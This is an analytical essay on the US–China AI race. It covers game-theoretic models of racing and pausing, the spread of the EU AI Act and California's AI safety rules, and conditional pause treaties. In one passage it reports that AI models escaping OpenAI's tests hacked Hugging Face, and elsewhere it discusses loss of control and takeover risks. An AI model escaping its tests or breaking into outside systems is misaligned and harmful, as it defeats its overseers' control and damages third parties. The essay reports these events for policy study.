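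Luck also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. Public knowledge of capabilities can reveal a wide gap, which leads states to compete less, or a narrow one, which leads them to cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. If AI progress remains partly a matter of luck, more openness between Washington and Beijing would probably reduce the danger.

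The model also covers a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then invests less in safety because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. If both sides' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, the formula for states that don't know their capabilities gives 45% less safety than when only the winner's counts. This weakens the case for a lone pause, because a country that spends its lead on precautions can still suffer from its rival's carelessness.

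These models treat the race as a single decision, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research improves. Much as in the rows above, racing is the only stable outcome at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk.

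In the pacing outcome, a firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses alone, while the follower races until it catches up. Pausing alone makes sense in the model because a follower behind the frontier adds no danger of its own. Real followers may well add danger if they are less careful or if a weaker AI system can already do great harm. Firms in the model also care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Pacing is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

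*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, deals with trust. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Each firm is also tempted to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation.

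A limited pause is one way to build trust. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version for companies in which one lab stops capability research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. In an assurance game, this could show a hesitant rival that restraint is possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would use the time to catch up, though resuming would limit the loss.

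People may race even when the payoffs favor caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and better paid. The risk from unsafe choices accumulated and could reach 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, beyond each person's attitude to risk. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is better evidence of competitive pressure than of how governments would treat a shared danger.

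### Whether a race to uncontrollable AI has a winner

Some opponents of racing argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it can't control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. A country would have to stay in control of its AGI to gain the decisive strategic advantage that supporters of racing expect, which would be enough to dominate every other country. Rapid self-improvement by AI could put one country far ahead, but it also makes loss of control more likely. A rival that sees itself falling behind could also steal the model or sabotage the data centers.

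They put this into a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the rival races. The added risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in that table, racing still scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back, and higher if the rival races. Their case therefore also needs the premise, which they defend, that a country's own restraint makes its rival substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

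The best objection to slowing alone is that a rival may race anyway, leaving much of the danger in place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. In Gan's longer simulation, a 12-month American pause with extra safety research cuts the leader's part of the catastrophe risk from 67 percentage points to 19, but the follower's only from 13 to 10. The total still falls a long way because the leader accounts for most of the risk before the pause. Without Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, however, the pause hardly lowers the total.

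*Safety Not Guaranteed* also models races to develop risky technology. When the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the dangerous technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the leader pauses alone for long enough to let that happen, it could create a second source of danger.

### Fear of an authoritarian lead

Others accept that AI could escape control but fear Chinese dominance more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. In a passage reproduced in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), Amodei argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the same risk of losing control that American companies try to prevent, and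 that if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

Gan's formula understates this fear, because it gives a country that waits the full value of survival even when its rival has control. Someone who thinks life under a foreign dictatorship is as bad as catastrophe would set that value to zero. The payoff from waiting is then −0.2 in every row. Chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and the last row becomes an assurance game, in which a country pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival until *p*₂ reaches 80%.

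Amodei's point about accidents has a different effect. If Chinese projects are so careless that an American pause would not reduce the risk, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal. At 0.5 each, a race is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.3, so pausing alone is a mistake. But a mutual pause is worth 2.5, compared with 1.7 for advancing alone. Greater danger from Chinese AI therefore weakens the case for pausing alone and strengthens the case for an agreement, provided Beijing sees the danger too.

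Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but objects that "a Chinese lead" is too vague to support so much fear. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units to build and use drones, and one country may lead in models while the other leads in robots. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. A large American lead would also be dangerous, since Beijing might move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent. The fear does need more support, but a government can have reason to worry about a rival's lasting advantage in cyberattacks even if it doesn't expect total domination.

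### Whether the race is real

A third group doubts that the United States and China are in a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line, and that the only lasting way to win a military contest in AI would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Abiri also doubts that leads last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

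If they are right, Gan's game sets *Z*, the value of strategic control, too high. Suppose it is 1 instead of 4. At Gan's original risks, the payoff is then 1.15 for a mutual pause, 0.8 for advancing alone, 0.6 for pausing while the rival advances, and 0.1 when both advance, so pausing is best whatever the rival does. A smaller prize can therefore justify pausing alone even if the risks are no higher. But this result again depends on development costs. If advancing cost no more than pausing, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, though only narrowly.

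The best reply to the argument that knowledge leaks to rivals is that some leads last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and experience that rivals can't easily copy. AI algorithms spread more easily, but they run on such chips. Self-improving AI could also make even a short lead decisive. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would require exponential returns, while most technologies show diminishing ones.

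China also may not be racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little government investment in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models with public weights, none of which they would expect in a real race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from the same year, describes China's leading developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. This evidence is more than a year old, and companies can race without orders from a government. Even Chinese restraint wouldn't settle whether to slow alone, because in a prisoner's dilemma a country does better by advancing even if its rival isn't racing.

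Talk of a race may also help to create one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks threatening to the other and provokes it to invest more. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's chip restrictions to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Beijing could see such restrictions as an attempt to win the race.

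The missile race of the 1950s shows that a country can race harder because it overestimates its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and that Premier Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States still expanded its arsenal to more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information about Chinese AI might reveal a similar mistake, but it might also show that the United States and China are nearly level, which in a decisive race would tempt both to cut corners on safety.

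## How one country's AI safety rules spread to others

Companies that sell worldwide sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere, so one government can change products sold far beyond its borders. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union's (EU) institutions, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without needing other governments' cooperation. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, companies such as Apple and Google came to apply the GDPR's standards in all their markets.

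If AI rules spread in the same way, a country that imposed a safety minimum would fall even less far behind its rivals, because their developers would follow the rule too. A limit on pace that spread this way would not need a treaty.

### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions for the effect, all of which must hold:

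1. **Market size.** The regulating country has so many wealthy consumers that few global companies can afford to leave.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish violations.
3. **Strict rules.** The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
4. **An inelastic target.** The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, but capital can go to another country.
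5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it impossible or too expensive to make a separate version for the regulated market.

Bradford thinks the fifth condition explains the most. A separate version for each market may be technically difficult or too expensive, and sometimes the law rules it out. Two global companies, for instance, can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

A country's AI safety rules can spread de facto, when companies choose to apply them everywhere, or de jure, when other governments copy them. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because a company that already follows a strict rule has a reason to lobby for its competitors to face it too.

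| Condition | Safety minimum for frontier models | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | A developer complies to keep its European customers | Losing those customers may cost less than falling behind |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator reads documents and tests models | The regulator has to check training and research inside foreign companies |
| Strict rules | EU duties go further than most | Nobody has adopted one yet |
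| Inelastic target | Customers stay where they are | Developers can train in another country |
| Non-divisibility | Developers sell the same tested model everywhere | A developer can't train at two speeds, but it can release later in one market |

The EU's capacity to regulate frontier models is still developing. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Some of its officials consider it understaffed, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. If the office struggles to review documents and test models,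 it would find it much harder to check how fast an American company does its research.

### How a company decides

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes the de facto effect as two decisions. A company decides whether to stay in the EU and then, if it stays, whether to follow the EU's rule everywhere or only there. The paper gives no formula, but the choice amounts to comparing three profits. Suppose a company earns *E* in the EU and *R* elsewhere. Complying costs *C*, maintaining a separate European version costs *D*, and following the rule outside the EU reduces profits there by *L*.

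| Choice | Profit |
|---|---|
| Leave the EU | *R* |
| Follow the rule only in the EU | *E* + *R* − *C* − *D* |
| Follow the rule everywhere | *E* + *R* − *C* − *L* |

The rule spreads if *L* is smaller than *D* and *C* + *L* is smaller than *E*.

A duty to test models easily meets both requirements. Alexander budgeted $25 million a year for testing, far less than a leading developer could earn in Europe. Once the developer has tested a model, selling it in Japan or Brazil costs nothing extra, so *L* is close to zero. Avoiding the tests outside Europe would mean training a second model, which could cost billions.

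A limit on training has the opposite problem. If the EU banned sales by any company that trains models above a certain size, a company couldn't comply only in Europe, because the ban would apply wherever it trained the model. *L* would be all the profit it lost elsewhere by having a weaker model. If a fifth of its profits came from the EU, it would lose less by leaving once the limit cut its other profits by more than a quarter. It might also leave over a smaller loss if it feared that a competitor would gain a permanent lead.

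If the EU instead required a 90-day wait before release, the developer could sell the model elsewhere at once. Europeans would get the model three months late, but *D* would be close to zero, so development would continue at nearly the same speed.

Bradford's example of mergers is the best reason to think a limit on pace could spread anyway. A merger, like a training run, is a single event, so a regulator that blocks it in a market the companies can't give up stops it worldwide. But a frontier developer that stops training could lose its place in the industry, which is a bigger loss than one abandoned deal, so it would stop only if the regulator's market were worth more to it than that place.

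Not every safety minimum spreads. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the effect to be strongest for rules that require "early forking", or changes early in a product's development, because a company that complied only in Europe would have to maintain two versions from that point on. A duty to remove material about cyberattacks from training data, as Moonshot did voluntarily, would require early forking, whereas a company can add a notice that users are talking to a chatbot for Europeans alone. Bans rarely spread, because a company can keep selling the banned product elsewhere. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, agree about bans but expect the rules for general-purpose models to spread more, because many companies build their products on a few large models and even a large developer might find a special European version too expensive.

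### Models that nobody sells in Europe

Controlling market access gives a regulator little leverage over a developer that keeps its model off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had far-reaching hacking abilities, and released a preview only to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix weaknesses in their software. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own models in May. Later that month Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco and ask for Mythos in person (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Anthropic eventually offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Agence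 Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

The EU had to ask for access to Mythos, a model that it considered a risk to its own security. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking abilities, so the episode isn't evidence that European rules drive models away. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since August, but lawyers disagree about whether this power covers models that a company only uses internally.

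The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act applies the phrase "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, to AI systems but not to models. On a simple reading, models used only internally are exempt. The paper finds it more persuasive that a model should count as being on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service, and developers usually build internal models into systems with tools and permissions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also concludes that the Act covers internal use. But the Act's definition of "putting into service" refers to a company's own use in the Union, so even the broader reading would probably not cover a model that its developer uses only in California.

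The models that hacked Hugging Face in July were escaping from OpenAI's tests and were not serving European customers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

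Companies that want to keep their European customers have a reason to answer the EU's questions, even if their legal duty to do so is unclear. The EU can therefore use its control over sales of a company's models to get information about models the company doesn't sell. But its strongest penalty is still the loss of European sales.

This weakness matters most for limits on pace. Amodei's speed limit concerns what a developer does with a new model before anyone outside the company uses it. A developer could follow every European rule for the models it sells while using an unreleased one to speed up its research.

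### What companies have done so far

The EU's code of practice is the best evidence that its safety minimums affect foreign frontier developers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, as well as France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the law.

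When a company tests a model to comply with EU rules, the tests also benefit customers elsewhere who use that model. But most developers that signed the EU's AI code of practice already tested their models and published safety frameworks, so their signatures don't show how much the EU changed what they do. The code may matter more if a company later wants to weaken a practice it has promised to keep.

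The evidence from other industries is weaker than it looks. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the AI Act in their disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, but that is only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. About 34 of those 96 (35%) were American.

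The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, so many of the 96 may cite it because they have to comply there, not because they apply it elsewhere. Citing a law doesn't prove that a company follows it. The foundation relied on publicly available information, and according to Thomson Reuters, 72% of the companies carried out no AI impact assessments. But Hajdari reports that the foreign companies citing the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. That could be the Act's influence, or careful companies may be more likely to mention it.

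According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American companies responded to the EU's 2022 law on online platforms by redesigning only their European services or making special versions for Europe. The article predicts that the AI Act will spread further than that law did, because running a separate system of AI governance for each market could be expensive and legally risky. This reasoning is more plausible for testing a model than for moderating posts, which a platform can do differently in each country.

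### Few governments have copied the EU

Fewer governments have copied the EU's AI Act than its supporters hoped. In 2025 Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA found that Peru had passed similar laws and that Canada and Brazil were drafting them. Norway was adopting the Act itself. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore preferred lighter rules. Bologa attributes this partly to the Act's complexity and high initial costs, and partly to governments expecting more benefit than risk from AI. Bologa says a scandal could change their minds, and the Act would then give them a ready-made template.

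South Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024 uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but adopts fewer of its requirements. Developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry and don't need an outside audit. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

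Many countries can copy a safety minimum without it having much effect on frontier AI. The most capable models come from the United States and China, so a Peruvian law does little to change how developers train them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was much more likely to influence the laws of states such as California than American federal law.

The EU has also delayed part of its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which its member states and parliament adopted on 8 July, postpones the main duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Crum also describes pressure from the Trump administration and from European companies and politicians,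 and reports that the Commission was already considering a pause in 2025.

The delay weakens the EU's claim to regulatory capacity, since a government is unlikely to copy duties that the EU can't yet apply. It also means nobody can yet test much of what Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022. They tentatively expected companies to apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems worldwide, such as those on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They were less certain about models that other companies build products on.

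The duties for general-purpose models remain in force, so the delay is not evidence against safety minimums for frontier developers. But the same regulation removes the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a binding act. Signing the frontier code therefore remains one way to comply, and a developer that refuses can't be forced to follow its details.

Crum thinks that governments will learn from one another instead of all adopting the EU's rules, and calls this "experimentalist governance". Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, so each government tries its own and copies what succeeds elsewhere. Limits on pace could spread this way too. If the United States tried a 60-day speed limit and its developers stayed ahead, other governments would have less reason to fear one. But they would first have to see the results, and a rival benefiting from the American delay might prefer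 not to copy it.

### From California to other states

State laws have spread faster than the EU's. New York and Illinois have followed California, and the three laws are similar enough that a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. Americans call this kind of spread the California effect, after the state's strict car emissions standards, which other states adopted.

A shared template can weaken an ambitious law and later give another state something to build on. New York dropped a requirement for regular outside audits when it moved closer to California's text, and Illinois then included its own audit requirement.

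It is unclear how much the EU's rules influenced California's. The two sets of rules overlap, but leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether one government copied another or both responded to the same problem.

California also has leverage over developers that the EU lacks, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Large developers regularly send the state risk assessments that cover models they use only internally. But this leverage depends on where the companies are, not on the size of California's market, so it doesn't extend to DeepSeek.

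None of the three states has limited the pace of AI development. If one did, developers might move restricted research to another state, since research is easier to move than sales. A federal limit would be harder to avoid because a company would have to leave the country and might not be able to take its chips. State laws could help bring about a federal one if companies lobbied Congress for a single standard, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought possible. But a federal standard could also override the state laws, as the House proposal would.

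### Whether foreign rules reach Chinese developers

There is little sign that Western safety minimums have changed how Chinese companies develop frontier models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do not appear on the EU's list of signatories. They may comply in other ways, and the law applies to them if they place models on the European market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says the same of all foreign developers, and Yicai told its Chinese readers in August that the law covers companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to Europe.

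The EU's influence over a Chinese company depends on how much the company earns there. In the formula above, when *E* is small, leaving costs less than accepting an expensive rule. Open-weight models are especially hard to control. If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw one, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, and the company would lose little if it had few paying customers in Europe. The American state laws have a similar gap, because a Chinese start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue would be exempt from the duties for large developers.

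Beijing might copy foreign rules even if Chinese companies ignored them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because it had already drawn on European laws on privacy, chemicals and hazardous substances. China's 2021 privacy law gives people GDPR-like protections against companies, but not against the state. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that China had begun to write its own AI rules, which left less for it to copy. Crum adds that DeepSeek's success seems to have reduced China's interest in working with other regulators.

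Foreign governments may influence Chinese developers more by testing their models than through laws. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 may have helped persuade Moonshot to make its successor worse at hacking, though no foreign law required this. Such tests can expose a dangerous model, but they give a company much less reason to slow down.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a stronger way to spread standards, which would work in four steps:

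1. Governments create an international AI organization and agree on minimum standards.
2. The organization certifies countries, not companies or models, by checking whether their governments enforce the standards.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to export AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to those countries.

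The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international organization audits how well governments oversee airlines. It also resembles Siegmann and Anderljung's "conditionality channel", in which a government uses trade requirements to make other governments adopt its rules. They considered this channel implausible for the AI Act, which contained few such requirements.

Certification would close the two main gaps in the Brussels effect. A company could no longer avoid the standards by making a special version for the regulated market, because its home government would have to enforce them for everything it develops. Governments would also have a reason to oversee models that companies never sell, since a country that failed to do so could lose its certificate and, as a result, the exports of all its AI companies. The incentive would be strongest if the largest markets joined. In 2022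 Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that the United States and the EU together accounted for more than half of the world's spending on AI.

The same system's standards could in principle include limits on pace, such as a cap on training compute or a waiting period before developers use a new model for research. Inspectors would then have to check secret research, which is much harder than checking whether a government has a testing law. Importers would have to identify goods that contain AI from an uncertified country and give them up. Identifying those goods would get harder as more companies use AI to design and make things. If the most capable models came from an uncertified country, the ban could hurt the countries that support it more than the country it targets.

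Gan's game gives a rough idea of how large the trade penalty would have to be. With the original numbers, advancing while the rival pauses is worth 0.7 more than a mutual pause, on a scale where national survival is worth 1, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.7. Few trade bans could do that much harm to a large country. But if strategic control is worth much less, a mutual pause is already better than advancing alone, and no penalty is needed. Trade sanctions would matter most between these extremes, where a government is tempted to race but doesn't think its future depends on winning.

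Safety minimums are easier to certify because a country gives up less by accepting them. A government that already requires its developers to test models and guard their weights could join with little extra effort, whereas a limit on pace would require the leading country to give up some of its lead. If the United States refused, the other members would have to shut out the models their own companies most wanted to use.

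## Limits that take effect only if other countries join

A government can pass a law that limits its AI developers' pace only while named rivals accept a comparable limit. This lets a country offer restraint without falling far behind if its rivals refuse. Two heads of AI companies have said they would support slowing down on similar terms. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

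### The parts of a conditional limit

Suppose Congress wants to cap the compute that developers may use to train a model, but only if China does the same. The law has to settle five things:

1. **The condition.** China might have to sign an agreement, pass a law, or actually keep its developers under the cap. A signature is the easiest of these to observe and proves the least.
2. **The certifier.** Someone has to declare that China has met the condition. This could be the president, a federal agency or an international body.
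3. **The evidence.** The certifier might rely on published Chinese rules, records of chip sales, satellite images of data centers or inspections.
4. **The rule in the meantime.** Until the certifier decides, American developers might be free to continue or might already face a weaker limit.
5. **The lapse.** If China breaks the cap, the American cap might end at once, end after a period for talks, or continue until Congress repeals it.

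The lapse gives a rival a reason to join. In Gan's game with its original numbers, a country gets 3.2 by advancing while its rival pauses and 2.5 if both pause, so it prefers to cheat. If American restraint ends as soon as China advances, China can't keep the 3.2. Its choice is between 2.5 for joining and 1.0 for a race, so it does better by joining. This works only if the United States quickly notices that China has advanced.

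### Three designs

The designs differ mainly in what happens before anyone else joins.

| Design | Before rivals join | Loss if nobody joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting law: no limit until rivals adopt one | Developers continue at full speed | None | Nobody has to move first |
| Trial limit: starts at once and lapses on a set date unless rivals match it | Developers slow down | The lead lost during the trial | Rivals can gain by joining late or not at all |
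| Two-step limit: a modest limit now, a stricter one if rivals join | Developers slow down a little | A small part of the lead, for as long as the modest limit lasts | The promised second step may persuade nobody |

A law that takes effect only if other countries join imposes no burden until they do, but it also does nothing to make AI safer in the meantime. At best, it shows a rival country exactly what that country would get in return for restraint, and it is more credible than a speech because the legislature has already voted for it.

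A trial limit gives the rival evidence that restraint is possible. Irving's limited pause is a trial limit that companies can adopt without a law. One lab stops capability research and resumes if the others don't follow. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much of its lead a country would lose by trying this. If the United States has a six-month lead and stops completely for three months, China closes 41% to 44% of the gap, depending on how much of its progress comes from diffusion. If American developers only halve their speed, China closes 21% to 22%.

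The trial is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the rival joins by more than *L*/*M*, where *L* is how much the trial lowers the country's payoff, whether or not the rival joins, and *M* is how much the country gains when a mutual pause replaces a mutual race. In Gan's numbers, *M* is 1.5 and pausing alone for the whole game lowers the payoff by 0.4. A trial that lowered it by a quarter of that, or 0.1, would have to raise the chance of the rival joining by about seven percentage points, and one that lowered it by the full 0.4 would have to raise the chance by about 27.

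Even a rival that wants an agreement has a reason to wait until the last day of the trial to accept, because until then it can narrow the gap without limiting itself. The leader should therefore expect to lose most of the lead that the trial puts at risk, and has good reason to keep the trial short.

### The EU's 2020 climate target

The European Union used the two-step design for its 2020 climate target. In March 2007 its leaders committed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They hoped the offer would help win a global agreement.

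The condition gave no number for "comparable" or "adequately", and the EU would judge for itself whether other countries had met it. Under the laws the EU passed in 2009, an international agreement would prompt a report from the European Commission, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to pass new legislation to move to 30%.

The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 produced only voluntary pledges. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level, which would have left them only a few percent below their 1990 level. China promised to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output, which allowed total emissions to keep growing. The EU concluded that others had not done enough and kept its own target at a 20% cut.

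The stricter target had also become cheaper. In May 2010 the Commission calculated that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion. It put the yearly cost of a 30% cut at €81 billion, only €11 billion more than leaders had originally been willing to pay for 20%. The British, French and German environment ministers argued for 30% that summer, while Poland and others resisted. The EU repeated its conditional offer for several years but never moved to 30%.

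EU emissions in 2020 were about 31% below their 1990 level. The pandemic accounts for part of this, but emissions were already down by about a quarter in 2019. In 2014 the EU set a target of a 40% cut by 2030, which it later raised to 55%, and it did not make either target depend on what other countries did.

The unconditional first step therefore stayed in place after the negotiations failed, which is the best argument for the design. The promised second step seems to have changed little. The extra ten percentage points were only about 1% of world emissions, far too small a reward for the United States or China to change its energy policy. The condition also gave opponents inside the EU a reason to refuse 30% after it had become affordable.

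An American offer to slow AI would give China a stronger incentive to join, because the United States has the most capable models and holding them back would improve both China's safety and its relative position. But it would put the United States at a greater disadvantage if China cheated. Deciding what counts as comparable would also be harder. Governments measure emissions in tonnes under common accounting rules, but no unit exists for the pace of AI progress. If China has a tenth as much compute as the United States, for example, an equal cap on compute could halve the largest American training runs without affecting any Chinese developer.

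Anthropic already follows a two-step pattern within the United States. It now imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and it wants the law to impose a longer one on every frontier developer.

### A treaty that waits for danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" whose limits depend on how dangerous models become. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause its development. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models.

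Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty also needs both the United States and China as members to be effective. According to an article in the South China Morning Post, these features together solve two problems. First, each country might refuse to regulate alone for fear of helping the other, and a treaty removes that fear. Second, nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive, but governments don't have to agree on a date if the treaty restricts development only when those systems are close. A government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little at first by signing, because it expects the pause to be years away.

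*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, without waiting for a test to show danger. In an intermediate version, from Scott Alexander's dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, America and China first build the means to enforce a pause, then agree on a "red line" that starts it and "green lines" that describe the methods of control they need to see before they end it. The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Alexander quotes, would start with a conditional pause among company leaders, then one between the United States and China, and then an international pause.

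### PauseAI's position

PauseAI's main demand in its *FAQ* is an international treaty. In its October 2024 proposal, however, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 right away, and named the United States and even California alone as the best places to start. The group added that nobody could expect a country to keep this up for long if others did not join, so the proposal resembles a trial limit without a fixed end date.

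PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a "unilateral supply-chain pause". A few companies design and make nearly all the chips for training AI, so whoever controls that supply could slow every developer in the world without a treaty. The pause would not depend on rivals' agreement as long as none could make its own chips, but a rival would probably see it as an attack rather than an offer. PauseAI's 2026 description of its work calls for a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty", which leaves room for countries to act before the treaty exists.

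### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American bill does not depend on other countries joining. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no condition about other countries. The bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models.

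The bill treats other countries only as targets of diplomacy. It would commit the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent it abroad. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged objections, some from the technology industry, to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

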